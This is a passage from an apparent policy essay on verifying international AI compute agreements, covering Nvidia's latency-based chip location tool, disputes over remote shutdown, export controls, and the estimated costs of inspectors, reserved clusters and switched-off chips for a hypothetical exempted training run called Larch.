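Chipmakers have resisted the act in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation, but it has since begun to require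 tracking.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that confirms the identity and location of accelerators. The tool already covered more than 100,000 accelerators, or about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Nvidia also promised to keep checking in person that delivered products were still at customers' sites.

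Fleet Intelligence estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The delay limits how far away an accelerator can be, because a signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an accelerator's answer within 6 milliseconds of asking, the accelerator is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal must travel both ways. Delaying the answer can make the accelerator seem farther away, but not closer. However, an owner who had copied the accelerator's secret key could have another computer near Singapore answer in its place.

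For Larch, such a location check would help answer only one of the verifier's four questions: which machines ran. It could show that accelerator 0412 was probably in the right region, but the result would be the same whether the building was used to train a predictor or an agent. The verifier would also need independent access to the results, because Nvidia designed the tool for customers to use in American export audits.

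Remote shutdown is much more controversial. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its accelerators do not and should not have kill switches, because hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over possible security risks in its H20 chips, and their statement mentioned the American proposals for tracking (Fortune, 2025). A treaty that relied on Nvidia to issue operating licences would therefore face opposition from both the company and China, one of the states it most needed to include.

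Export controls make cooperation harder still. The December defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators to China for 18 months, according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. A Commerce Department rule already restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If these controls work, Chinese operators will depend more on older accelerators and Chinese ones, which will lack any new features built into Nvidia's latest chips. Jointly designed devices that fit several makes of accelerator would be a better basis for a treaty between America and China.

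### What a verifier could require in the meantime

Until better hardware arrives, verification has to rely more on people and physical controls. Koopmanschap and Barten think that the inspectors, cameras and shutdowns in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, combined with outside measurements and recomputation, would be technically sufficient once owners had moved their chips into monitored sites. They leave aside the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which could be severe. Only one of the eight treaty proposals they compare would gather chips in monitored facilities.

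A regulator could introduce this on a smaller scale by reserving one inspected cluster for exempted runs. With no other customers, any undeclared work would break the rules, and inspectors could prepare the building before the first run. Several developers could take turns using the cluster, so each would not need its own site. Shrinking the cluster to 1,024 H100s would leave inspectors with 128 servers to check instead of 512, but Larch would take 140 days instead of 35. A few Vera Rubin racks might be the best compromise, since a single rack could in theory finish the run in about seven weeks.

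No one seems to have published an estimate of what these arrangements would cost for an exempted run. The rough calculations below assume that an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, and use the Congressional Budget Office's average of $240,000 a year for each additional export-control employee. Twenty inspectors could keep about four people on duty around the clock.

| Requirement | Example | Approximate cost |
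|---|---|---|
| Reserved cluster | 4,096 H100s that stand idle for half of each year | $36 million a year in lost rental |
| Resident inspectors | 20 people for Larch's 35 days | $460,000 in pay and benefits |
| Unfitted chips switched off | 10,000 of the operator's other H100s for 35 days | $17 million in lost rental |

At the same price, renting Larch's own accelerators for 35 days would cost about $6.9 million. The inspectors would add about 7 per cent to that, not counting their travel and equipment. Switching off 10,000 other accelerators would more than triple the cost of the run.

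Resident inspectors are the cheapest of the three options, and any exemption granted before better hardware exists should require them. They could watch repairs and storage, and guard the equipment that recomputes Larch's steps. They could not tell by watching the servers whether the accelerators were training a predictor, so the operator would still have to supply signed reports and logs.

Switching chips off is expensive, but it is the easiest requirement to check. The accelerators should be using no power, so an inspector with a power meter does not have to distinguish one kind of training from another. The rule makes most sense for spare accelerators at the same site as the exempted run, where an operator could most easily use them in secret. Applying it to all of a company's older accelerators would stop much lawful work, and few companies would accept that in return for permission to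 train one predictor.

A government could ease these requirements as each new protection becomes available. For example, once inspectors can rely on tamper-evident enclosures, they might visit at random instead of staying on site permanently. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable automatic checks to reduce monitoring costs and so make an agreement more attractive. Until then, the capacity of the inspected sites would limit the number of exempted runs. A regulator with one cluster of Larch's size could supervise at most ten 35-day runs a year.
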